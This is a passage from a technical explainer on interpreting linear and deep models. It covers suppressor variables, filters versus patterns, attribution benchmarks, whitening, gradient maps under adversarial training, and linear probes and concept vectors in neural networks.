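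Clark and colleagues applied 16 methods to logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. One measure was the share of a map's importance that fell on the shapes. Another was the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to move that importance onto the correct pixels, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For comparison, they scored random maps, the image itself and two edge detectors, none of which uses the model.

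Most methods did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector called the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them in the moving-shapes and exclusive-or tasks. It compares each pixel with its neighbours, so it responds to the outline of a shape and hardly at all to a smooth background. It would mark the same outline even if the shape had nothing to do with the label. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark without revealing anything about the model.

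PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem and best of all on exclusive-or, but worse on moving shapes. They learn patterns from the whole training set, which helps when the shapes are always in the same places. The exclusive-or problem suits them especially well because both shapes appear in every image. The moving-shapes problem is the closest of the four to ordinary object recognition, so the worse results there are consistent with the doubts about using patterns in networks that process photographs.

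The drop on smoothed backgrounds cannot be attributed entirely to suppressors, because fainter shapes may also have made the explanations worse. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models reached at least 80 percent accuracy, which often required different strengths for different backgrounds. For moving shapes, the weight of the signal was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise, and for the multiplicative problem it was 0.64 and 0.04. The exclusive-or problem allows a fairer comparison because the weight was 0.1 with both kinds of noise.

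The exclusive-or problem also departs from the rule that an important feature must be associated with the target. In both classes, each shape is equally often positive and negative, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues describe their set of important pixels as equivalent to the set the rule gives, but in the exclusive-or problem the pixels count as important only because of how the images were made.

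### Whitening the inputs

Suppressors can cancel noise only if the noise is correlated across features, so removing the correlations before training might help. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tests this idea.

One form of whitening, called sphering, replaces the features x with new coordinates whose covariance matrix is the identity:

z = Σx^(−1/2) x

where Σx^(−1/2) is the inverse of the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix. A filter w for the original features corresponds to a filter u for the new ones:

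u = Σx^(1/2) w, so that u·z = w·x

Applying the formula for a pattern to the new coordinates gives

Cov(z, u·z) / Var(u·z) = u / (u·u)

The pattern is now proportional to the filter, so a map of the weights in these coordinates also shows where the output appears.

The trouble is that the coordinates are no longer pixels. In the example with c = 0.8 and s₁ = s₂ = 1, the second coordinate is

z₂ = 1.18x₂ − 0.30x₁

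It contains some of x₁ and therefore some of the signal. The model is right to give it a weight, but someone who draws that weight at the position of x₂ will again mark the suppressor:

| Map | Second entry relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Original filter, w | −0.80 |
| Filter in whitened coordinates, Σx^(1/2) w | −0.37 |
| Original pattern, proportional to Σx w | 0 |

Sphering applies the square root of the covariance matrix, so it goes only halfway from the filter to the pattern.

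*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* examines five transformations. Three of them, including sphering, use a symmetric square root and leave a nonzero weight on the suppressor's coordinate in the two-feature model. The fourth, Cholesky whitening, only rescales the first feature and removes from each later feature whatever the earlier ones predict. The suppressor's coordinate therefore has a nonzero weight when the suppressor comes second, but a weight of zero when it comes first. The weight is zero in that order because the suppressor, x₂, has the same average in both classes and the whitening has already removed the shared noise from the other coordinate. The paper reports a nonzero weight for this order too, but its calculation seems to leave the class means in the old order.

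The fifth transformation, partial regression, replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from all the others. The suppressor's weight then vanishes. The paper expects this to fail with more than two features, yet for the best linear model it holds in any number of dimensions, provided that Σx has an inverse. The remainder of feature i is

rᵢ = τᵢ(Σx⁻¹x)ᵢ

where τᵢ is the variance of that remainder. The best filter is proportional to Σx⁻¹a, so up to scale the output is

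w·x = a·Σx⁻¹x = a₁r₁/τ₁ + … + aₙrₙ/τₙ

The weight on each remainder is aᵢ/τᵢ, which is zero wherever the pattern is zero. Partial regression therefore achieves before training what the conversion formula achieves after it. The suppressor is still useful because it is now part of the other features' remainders.

The experiments gave a different ranking. They used 8-by-8-pixel versions of the tetromino problems with smoothed backgrounds, and new models trained on the transformed images. Averaged over 16 explanation methods and all the problems, the three symmetric transformations brought the scores almost back to the level for independent noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. Most of the problems were nonlinear, and the argument for partial regression does not apply to those. Smoothing also makes each pixel almost perfectly predictable from its neighbours, so the remainders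 are tiny and hard to estimate accurately.

The symmetric transformations may have worked well because the noise was made by smoothing, which correlates nearby pixels. Sphering undoes much of this correlation by subtracting a fraction of the neighbouring pixels' values from each pixel, so importance assigned to the wrong pixel is probably still close to the right one. If distant features share noise, as electrodes on the chest and scalp do, whitening can place importance far from the signal.

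The benefit varied between explanation methods and models. According to the paper, whitening cannot in general separate signal from noise when there are more independent sources than features, because the new coordinates must then mix the two.

### Watermarks and brightness

Attribution maps may also mark features for reasons unrelated to noise cancellation. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compared the effects of what a model had learned and how conspicuous a feature was.

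The researchers trained convolutional networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative and the network could benefit only from removing its effect. In the third, there were no watermarks. Five ways of splitting the data and five random starting points gave 25 networks per condition.

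The networks did learn different things, as their AUROC for telling dogs from cats shows:

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally common | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Networks trained with the watermark as a clue relied on it and did worse when it was no longer informative. Networks trained with watermarks that were equally common across classes performed about the same in every test.

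Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods: DeConvNet, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two variants of LRP. For each image, they divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, however the network had been trained. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variance in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue or equally common in training explained only 2 to 3 percent.

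These percentages are not directly comparable, because adding a watermark to an image is a drastic change, while the association between watermark and class in training was only moderate. A stronger association might have explained more of the variance. Either way, networks that relied on the watermark and networks that were almost unaffected by it produced nearly the same maps, so a user cannot tell from a bright watermark in a map which kind of network produced it. In 2024, Haufe and colleagues made the related theoretical point that a method that cannot separate suppressors from features associated with the target also cannot show whether a model relies on a confounder.

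The results for networks trained without watermarks are a weaker part of the argument. The explanation maps gave the watermark even more importance for these networks than for the others, which Clark and colleagues take as evidence that conspicuousness matters more than learning. But watermarks also made these networks less accurate, lowering their AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks were equally common in both classes. The maps may therefore have correctly shown that the output depended on the watermark.

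Another experiment reversed the colour scale, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. Yet the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it for gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, and for Integrated Gradients in two of the three training conditions. These methods multiply gradients by pixel values or by differences from a reference image, so on the original scale bright pixels get high scores partly because their values are high. DeConvNet and the other variant of LRP still marked the watermark, much as an edge detector does.

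A separate study of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles changed the lightness of whole images. All methods except DeConvNet assigned more importance to the lightness channel when test images were brighter, whether or not lightness had been a clue during training.

The results cover one type of network and five methods at their default settings, but not the plain gradient, PatternNet or PatternAttribution. Clark and colleagues warn that earlier successes of attribution methods may have been partly accidental, because the informative object was also the most conspicuous. They extend the warning to benchmarks that use artificial lesions in medical images, because the lesions can stand out from the surrounding tissue.

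### Patterns for local linear explanations

PatternNet computes a pattern for every unit of a network. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a simpler approach called PatternLocal, which works with any model. It first uses a method such as LIME to fit a linear approximation with weights w around one input x*. Then it collects real training examples, gives more weight to those near x*, and computes the approximation's output for each:

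ỹ = w·x

Finally, it regresses the features on this output:

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The covariance and variance use the weighted examples, and λ is the strength of a ridge penalty. This applies the conversion used in brain imaging to one neighbourhood of the data. The regression uses ỹ instead of the true label in order to explain the model and not just the task.

Their example combines noise cancellation with exclusive-or. There are two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d:

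x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, which the best model recovers from (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Apart from a common factor, the gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so the suppressor x₃ usually has a nonzero gradient. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1). If all three sources have a variance of 1, the covariance matrix turns this into

(2 − 2 + 1, −1 + 4 − 1, 1 − 2 + 1) = (1, 2, 0)

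The suppressor's score is now zero, while the other two features keep their gradients.

Gjølbye and colleagues state that this works for any weighting that depends only on distance from x*. Their proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, however, and concentrating on nearby examples changes those covariances. Suppose the weights follow a Gaussian bell curve of width h around x*. The local covariance matrix is then

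(Σx⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹

and the suppressor's score depends on the width:

| Width h | Score of x₃ relative to x₂ |
|---|---|
| Very large | approaches 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Very small | approaches 0.5, as in the gradient |

In a very small neighbourhood, the weighted examples look like a round cloud without correlations, so the pattern has the same direction as the filter. A wide neighbourhood preserves the correlations needed to identify the suppressor but makes the explanation less local.

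On the 64-by-64-pixel tetromino images, PatternLocal placed importance closer to the shapes than the other attribution methods did in the exclusive-or and moving-shape tests. Gjølbye and colleagues call these improvements significant and plot them across signal strengths, but give no single percentage for them in the main text. For moving shapes on smoothed backgrounds, PatternLocal still did much better than the other attribution methods, but no better than the edge detectors.

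PatternLocal was also tested on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. In the examples shown, its maps matched the lesions better than LIME's, and the edge detectors failed because the lesions lacked clear edges.

These results probably show PatternLocal and its competitors at their best. For every dataset and signal strength, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to bring its maps as close as possible to the known answer on a validation set. This makes the comparison fair, but nobody can do this on real data when the answer is unknown. Users would then have to partly guess the neighbourhood width, which determines how much of the suppressor remains.

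PatternLocal also requires training examples that are similar to the input, and features that mean the same thing in each example. These requirements are reasonable for brain scans taken from a standard view. In ordinary photographs, a pixel may show a cat's ear in one picture and the sky in another, so its covariance with the output is hard to interpret.

### From artificial to natural data

How far the results apply to natural data depends mainly on how much noise its features share. In the 64-pixel benchmark at the highest signal strength, the signal had a weight of 0.08 and the distractor 0.46. Wilming and colleagues say that the influence of suppressors may differ considerably between fields, and they do not claim that their scores hold generally. They recommend that researchers run simulations with realistic data from their own field before relying on a method.

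Natural suppressors are also unlikely to be completely unrelated to the target. If x₂ in the two-feature example contains a tenth of the signal, the pattern is (1, 0.1) and the best weights are proportional to (0.92, −0.70), compared with (1, −0.8) before. x₂ still serves almost entirely to cancel noise, and its weight has the opposite sign to its pattern. But it is now associated with the target, so any score for it would pass a test that only separates associated from unassociated features. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the right score is unclear in such cases.

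## Reading the gradient map of a deep network

Someone who reads a gradient map usually has one photograph, one trained network and no correct answer to compare the map with. Part of the linear theory still applies, because many image classifiers consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network's output is

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

where w(x) and b(x) stay constant. The gradient is w(x), the filter of a linear model that computes exactly what the network computes at this input. Kindermans and colleagues therefore describe such a network as producing a separate linear function for each data point.

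A network with two hidden units is enough to show this:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 10)

| Input | Active units | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | First | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |
| (14, 12) | Both | x₁ − 10 | (1, 0) |
| (4, 12) | Second | x₂ − 10 | (0, 1) |

Each of these filters can contain weights that only cancel noise. The measurements on VGG-16 suggest that units in trained networks do cancel distractors. Kindermans and colleagues also give an intuitive reason to expect this. Successive layers make a network insensitive to more and more kinds of variation, and cancelling a distractor is one way to do that.

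The region in which one filter applies exactly may be tiny. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, note that it typically ends before the nearest input that the network would classify differently. They still used the gradient to estimate the distance to that input, dividing the difference between two class scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. For 1,000 images each from MNIST and ImageNet, the estimates correlated highly with distances found by direct search. The local filter is therefore often fairly accurate a little beyond its own region.

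A gradient map describes only one direction of change. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 small photographs for changes that alter the predicted class, each perpendicular to all earlier ones. With normally trained networks, they found about 50 such changes per image before the changes became visible.

### Why the conversion to a pattern breaks down

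The conversion needs a covariance matrix, but a deep network applies different filters to different images, so it is unclear which images to compute it from. The whole dataset includes images to which the network applies other filters. One could use only images that activate exactly the same units, but in a large network no other image may do so. PatternLocal uses images near the one in question, and its result depends on how near they must be.

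Moving objects cause a separate problem. Suppose an image is a ring of ten grey pixels, except for one bright and one dark pixel next to each other at a random place. In class A the dark pixel follows the bright one clockwise, and in class B it precedes it. Give bright, grey and dark the values 1, 0 and −1. The following network separates the classes perfectly:

f(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ − 1.5)

The network outputs 0.5 for every image in class A and 0 for every image in class B. In both classes, each pixel is bright in a tenth of the images and dark in another tenth. Each pixel therefore has exactly zero covariance with the class and with the output, so the global pixel-by-pixel pattern is zero everywhere.

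The gradient is more informative here. For an image in class A, it is 1 at the bright pixel, −1 at the dark one and 0 elsewhere, so it locates the object. The hidden units also have useful patterns, because each unit is active only when the object lies on its two pixels. This is an advantage of PatternNet's unit-by-unit approach over a single pattern for the whole image.

### Two neighbouring pixels

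Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, which gives a model plenty of noise to cancel. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have noise with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The class means are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so both pixels are brighter in the positive class and the signal pattern is a = (1, 0.5). The best filter is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹a = (1 − 0.9 × 0.5, 0.5 − 0.9 × 1) / 0.19 ∝ (0.55, −0.40)

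The second pixel has a negative gradient even though it is positively related to the class. It contains half as much signal as the first pixel but nearly the same noise, so subtracting part of it from the first removes more noise than signal. This filter misclassifies 9 percent of inputs, compared with 16 percent for the first pixel alone. Using the pattern as the filter would misclassify 20 percent, because it adds the shared noise from both pixels together.

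The signal is the same in every row of this table:

| Noise correlation | Second weight relative to the first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.73 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second pixel's usefulness as signal and its usefulness for cancelling noise offset each other exactly, so it looks black in a gradient map even though it is related to the class. At 0.9, it has a large negative gradient, which appears as a bright spot in a map of absolute values.

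| Gradient at a pixel | What it establishes | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Large and positive | Raising this pixel alone raises the score | The pixel carries signal, cancels noise or does both |
| Near zero | A small change to this pixel alone hardly matters | The pixel is irrelevant, repeats information from others, has offsetting roles, or feeds units that are switched off |
| Large and negative | Raising this pixel alone lowers the score | The pixel is darker in this class, cancels noise, or is brighter in this class but shares noise with a better pixel |

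The middle column's statements about sensitivity hold whatever the reason, provided the change is small. The predicted effect of changing several pixels together is the sum of each change times that pixel's gradient. With the filter (0.55, −0.40), raising the second pixel by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.04. Adding a faint copy of the signal, (0.1, 0.05), raises the output by 0.055 − 0.020 = 0.035. The filter therefore responds positively to the object even though it responds negatively to one of the pixels that the object brightens.

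These predictions concern edits to the network's input, not changes in the scene. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that attributions support causal conclusions only when combined with assumptions about how the data are generated.

### Robust training in a linear model

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier fail. Adversarial training applies such attacks during training so that the network learns to withstand them. Networks trained this way often have gradient maps that look much more like the object in the image, and a linear model shows one reason why.

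Let the label y be 1 or −1 and the score be w·x. The logistic loss for one example is

log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

An L2 attack of size ε may add any vector of length at most ε to the input. The most harmful one points straight against the correct answer, along −y w, and lowers y w·x by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The loss under attack is therefore

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖))

The extra term penalizes long weight vectors. The penalty most affects a filter that cancels noise, because cancellation leaves only a small difference between large readings, and the filter needs large weights to amplify that difference.

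To see where the weights end up, let m = E[yx], the average input after flipping the sign of every example from the negative class. For balanced classes and centred data, m is the covariance of each feature with the label, which is the pattern. The function log(1 + exp(t)) lies on or above its tangent at zero, log 2 + t/2. The average loss under attack is therefore at least

log 2 + ½(ε‖w‖ − w·m)

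Setting all weights to zero gives a loss of exactly log 2, so the best weights cannot do worse than that. Unless they are all zero, they must satisfy w·m ≥ ε‖w‖. Dividing by both lengths gives

cos θ ≥ ε/‖m‖

where θ is the angle between the weights and the pattern. As ε approaches ‖m‖ from below, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction turns towards the pattern. Once ε reaches ‖m‖, the best the model can do is to ignore the input.

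For Gaussian classes with equal covariances, we can solve the problem further. The best weights have the same direction as those of ridge regression, (Σ + λI)⁻¹a, and the attack size determines λ:

ε = λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹a‖

In the example with two neighbouring pixels, the pattern has a length of about 1.12, and training against stronger attacks has these effects:

| Attack size ε | Second weight relative to the first | Errors on unattacked inputs |
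|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | 8.7% |
| 0.2 | −0.51 | 10.1% |
| 0.44 | 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 19.4% |
| Approaching 1.12 | Approaches 0.50 | Approaches 19.7% |

As with a ridge penalty, the map improves but the model cancels less noise, and its errors more than double. The gradient fully matches the pattern only if the attacks are almost strong enough to move one class's average input to the midpoint between the classes. Practical attacks on images may be much weaker relative to the signal, so by this argument the gradient should turn only part of the way toward the pattern.

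*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reaches a similar result by fitting two Gaussian classes under attack. The estimated means stay correct, but the estimated covariance matrix blends with the identity matrix as attacks grow stronger. The paper's theorem on gradients guarantees an improvement only for the worst-aligned signal direction. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) describes the same idea geometrically. It conjectures that ordinary training tilts a network's class boundary along directions in which the data vary little, and that adversarial training removes the tilt.

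The result also depends on how one measures the size of an attack. An L∞ attack may change every feature by up to ε, so it adds a lasso penalty, ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), to the exponent instead of ε‖w‖. In the two-pixel example, the weights now turn towards (1, 0) as ε approaches 1, and the second pixel disappears from the map even though it carries signal. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses such an implicit penalty to explain why a ResNet50 trained against L∞ attacks on ImageNet has sparse gradient maps. A clean map with few bright pixels may therefore omit part of the pattern.

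### Evidence from deep networks

Etmann and colleagues measured how closely a gradient g resembles an image x with the alignment score |x·g|/‖g‖. For a linear classifier without a constant term, this score equals the distance from x to the class boundary, so more robust classifiers have more aligned gradients by definition. To test deep networks, they trained 16 models on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven settings. They used a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which also makes networks more robust, instead of adversarial training.

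ImageNet models with higher median robustness had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment levelled off in the most robust models. Within a single ImageNet model, however, an image's robustness had no visible relation to the alignment of its gradient. Etmann and colleagues attributed this to the network's nonlinearity, and found signs that the penalty made the ImageNet models more linear. Paiton and colleagues later found that adversarial training moved class boundaries further from the images and made them flatter, and that the training method affected both more than the architecture did.

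Alignment with an image differs from alignment with the signal because an image also contains the distractor. For the heartbeat recording (4, 3), the filter (1, −1) has an alignment of 0.7 and the true pattern (1, 0) has an alignment of 4. The highest possible alignment is 5, for a gradient proportional to the recording itself, which is mostly heartbeat.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients help to predict the label. In each image, they kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero and trained a new network on the results. They did the same with the smallest gradients and compared the two networks' accuracies. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy when the researchers kept less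 than about 40 percent of the pixels. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave higher accuracy.

They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with three other architectures. When they kept 20 percent of the pixels, the largest gradients had a disadvantage of about 5 percentage points for one standard network and advantages of about 2 and 1 points for the other two. After adversarial training, the advantage was about 15 points. Part of this advantage may come from the shape of the mask. If the largest gradients trace the outline of a horse, a new network can recognise the outline even if the pixels inside it are uninformative.

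Shah and colleagues' other experiment supports a different explanation of misleading gradients. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a square patch unrelated to the class. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blacking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients marked both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients also marked only the digit.

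Noise cancellation is an unlikely explanation, because the patch looks much the same in every image. Shah and colleagues call the effect "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. A network that has to detect digits in both blocks may respond to a faint stroke in either one.

A simplified version shows why robust training helps. Suppose that one of five positions contains the label, 1 or −1, and the others contain 0. A network that adds up the five values is always right, and its gradient is 1 at every position. But an attack that changes each value by 0.35 can turn a sum of 1 into 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. A robust network can ignore any value between −0.35 and 0.35. It still detects the label, and its gradient is zero at the empty positions. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on such data, standard training produced equal gradients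 at all five positions, while training against attacks of 0.35 concentrated the gradient on the position with the label. Unlike in the two-pixel example, the robust network loses no accuracy.

A third explanation is that the training data leave part of the gradient undetermined. If two pixels are equal in every training image, adding 100(x₁ − x₂) to a score doesn't change its value on those images, but it changes the gradient by (100, −100). *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training discourages such additions because an attacker can exploit them.

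Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju developed this explanation further in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They assumed that natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. They proved that the less sensitive a network is to small random changes that leave this surface, relative to changes in general, the more closely its gradient lies along the surface. To test this, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods and used another network to estimate 128 directions along the surface at each image.

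Moderately robust training reduced sensitivity to changes off the surface and left sensitivity along it roughly constant. The gradients also became more like those of a diffusion model, an image generator used as a reference for what natural images look like. With still stronger robust training, the networks became insensitive to changes along the surface too. Accuracy then fell steeply, and the gradients looked less natural again. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found a related change during ordinary training on MNIST-based images. The gradients quickly aligned with the surface, then drifted away as the network fitted the labels more closely.

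Srinivas and colleagues also claim that the best possible classifier has no gradient on distractors, which is not true in general. For linear models, they argue that a feature uncorrelated with the label should get zero weight because any other weight would only add error. The heartbeat electrode is a counterexample because its weight removes error coming from the other electrode. They make the same mistake in their general proof, where they assume that a distractor independent of the label stays independent of it once the other pixels are known.

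Their experiment with a known distractor does not test this case. They placed a fixed letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit and added noise to one or the other. The robust network was relatively much less sensitive to noise on the letter than the standard network was. But the letter never varied along with noise on the digit, so using it for cancellation would not have helped either network.

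The three explanations have different implications for accuracy. Giving up useful noise cancellation should increase errors, while removing leakage or undetermined parts of the gradient need not. The block experiment and the moderately robust CIFAR-10 networks therefore suggest that some improvements in gradient maps have little to do with noise cancellation. However, Shah and colleagues' robust networks were less accurate than standard ones on all four natural datasets, as one would expect if robust training also removed something useful.

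*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* gives direct evidence that standard networks use real information that people cannot see. The experimenters changed each training image imperceptibly so that a standard network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class, so the labels looked random to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A gradient map that looks like noise may therefore correctly show what a standard network responds to.

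Recent work continues to find object-like gradients in robust networks. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face recognition models trace the eyes, nose and mouth. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes maps sparser but can also make them less stable by one measure, and that smoothing the network's internal feature maps restores stability. A robust network's map does not explain the standard network it replaces, because the two are different models. The robust network may have a clearer map yet ignore some of the useful information.

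### Checks on a map

Before interpreting a map, one should decide which output to differentiate. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding 100x₁ to every score, where x₁ is the first pixel, changes no probability, but it can make that pixel the brightest in every class's map. The gradient of the difference between two scores avoids this problem because the added term cancels. Etmann and colleagues use the scores of the predicted class and its closest competitor, so their map shows what would move the decision from one to the other.

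If the features have fixed meanings, one can also compute each feature's covariance with that output over many inputs and compare it with the gradient. At the second of the two neighbouring pixels, the covariance and the gradient have opposite signs. A large gradient with a covariance near zero suggests a suppressor, but it may also come from an interaction between features, leakage or a moving object. In the ring of ten pixels, this comparison would wrongly cast doubt on a good map.

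Another check is to change the highlighted region and run the network again. Blacking out the uninformative patch in Shah and colleagues' images showed that the networks' decisions did not rely on it, even though it was bright in the gradient map. If the output changes, the network depends on the region, but the region may still carry no signal, as with the heartbeat electrode.

Replacing a region with the same region from other images can help distinguish the two cases. The test compares the model's average output when the replacements come from the positive class with its average output when they come from the negative class. For a pure suppressor in a linear model, the two averages are equal. The second of the two neighbouring pixels has a weight of −0.40, and its value is on average 1 higher in the positive class, so positive replacements lower the output by 0.40 relative to negative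 ones. This difference shows that the pixel carries information about the class, and its sign shows how the model uses it. The result is less certain in a deep network because the composite images may be unlike anything in the training data.

The most direct test of whether a map marks noise cancellation is to add a known distractor to the images and retrain the network. One can add a faint texture to the object and to an empty corner of each image, with random strengths chosen independently of the label. In one version of the dataset the two strengths are equal, so the network can use the corner to determine how much texture to subtract from the object. In the other the strengths are independent of each other, so the corner is useless. The corner looks the same in both versions, which controls for how conspicuous it is. If it becomes brighter in the map only when the strengths are equal,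 the map is marking noise cancellation. Retraining is necessary because the original images did not contain this texture, so the network did not learn to cancel it. The test shows how a method behaves with a known distractor, but it cannot identify which bright regions in the original map cancel noise.

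## Linear probes and concept directions inside networks

Researchers also fit linear models to a network's activations, the numbers each layer produces for an input. A layer in a typical language model produces several thousand of them. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these activations to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is true. Training the probe does not change the network. As with a decoder for brain recordings, success on new inputs shows that the layer contains information about the concept.

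A probe is a backward model, so its weight vector is a filter, and some of its weights may serve only to cancel noise. The noise includes everything besides the probed concept that varies between texts, such as topic, length and grammar. The probe is linear even though the network is not, so converting the filter to a pattern avoids the difficulties of gradient maps over pixels.

### The difference between two averages

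Let y be 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share of inputs with the concept. The average activations are μ₁ with the concept and μ₀ without it. Then

E[xy] = pμ₁ and E[x] = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀

Since E[y] = p, the covariance of the activations with the label is

Cov(x, y) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The variance of y is p(1 − p), so dividing by it leaves μ₁ − μ₀. The pattern of a yes-or-no concept is therefore the difference between two averages, usually called the mean difference.

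The best linear probe for Gaussian classes is linear discriminant analysis, whose weights convert to this same direction.

Probes trained on real activations come close to this result. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once. They labelled each copied state by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained 150 probes to predict this label, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine similarity between a probe's pattern and the mean difference was 0.99, but the median between its weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other.

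The weights also depended more on the training questions than the patterns did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns, which is consistent with experience from brain recordings.

### Detecting a concept and adding it

The filter is better for detecting a concept, because cancelling noise reduces errors. But researchers also use concept directions for steering, which means changing a network's output by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. There is a reason to prefer the pattern for steering.

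In the two-channel Gaussian example, the filter is (1, 2), the pattern is (1, 0), and the class averages are (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). Adding three times the pattern to the negative class average gives the positive class average and raises the probe's output, x₁ + 2x₂, by 3. Adding 0.6 times the filter, or (0.6, 1.2), raises the output by the same amount but gives (−0.9, 1.2), which resembles neither class. Channel 1 has moved only a fifth of the way to the positive average, and channel 2 is about three standard deviations from its average in either class.

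The effect of each step on the output depends on the later layers. If they use only channel 1, the step along the filter has a fifth of the effect of the step along the pattern. If they compute x₁ + 2x₂, both steps have the same effect, although the one along the filter is less than half as long. The reason to use the pattern is that it imitates the change that normally accompanies the concept, but it does not guarantee the largest effect on the output.

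Studies differ in whether they steer models with the mean difference or with probe weights. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a logistic probe to predict whether a model will call a software tool, but steers that decision with the mean difference. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers with the weights of probes that distinguish pairs of emotions.

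### Concept vectors in image classifiers

In image networks, such directions are called concept activation vectors, and most researchers take them from a classifier's weights. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed using patterns instead, citing PatternNet and the work on brain imaging.

The experiments used three datasets with known concepts: skin photographs with an added timestamp, hand X-rays with increased brightness, and artificial birds with exchangeable parts. For each image, the difference between the activations with and without the concept was taken to be the true direction. The pattern was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and for every dataset. The weights were better at separating images with and without the concept.

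The alignment result follows partly from how the comparison is set up, because if two groups of images differ only in the concept, the difference between their averages estimates the average of the paired differences. The measurements still show that ordinary concept vectors deviate from that direction in a real network.

The choice between filter and pattern affects TCAV, a test that takes the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of a class score with respect to the activations. A positive product means that a small step along the vector raises the score. Suppose the score is x₁ − x₂ and the concept adds (1, 1) to the activations, so it has no effect on the score. If a strong distractor varies along (1, 0), the best filter for the concept is close to (0, 1), and the product is about −1. One would wrongly conclude that the concept counts against the class. Using the pattern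 (1, 1) as the concept vector gives the correct product, 1 − 1 = 0.

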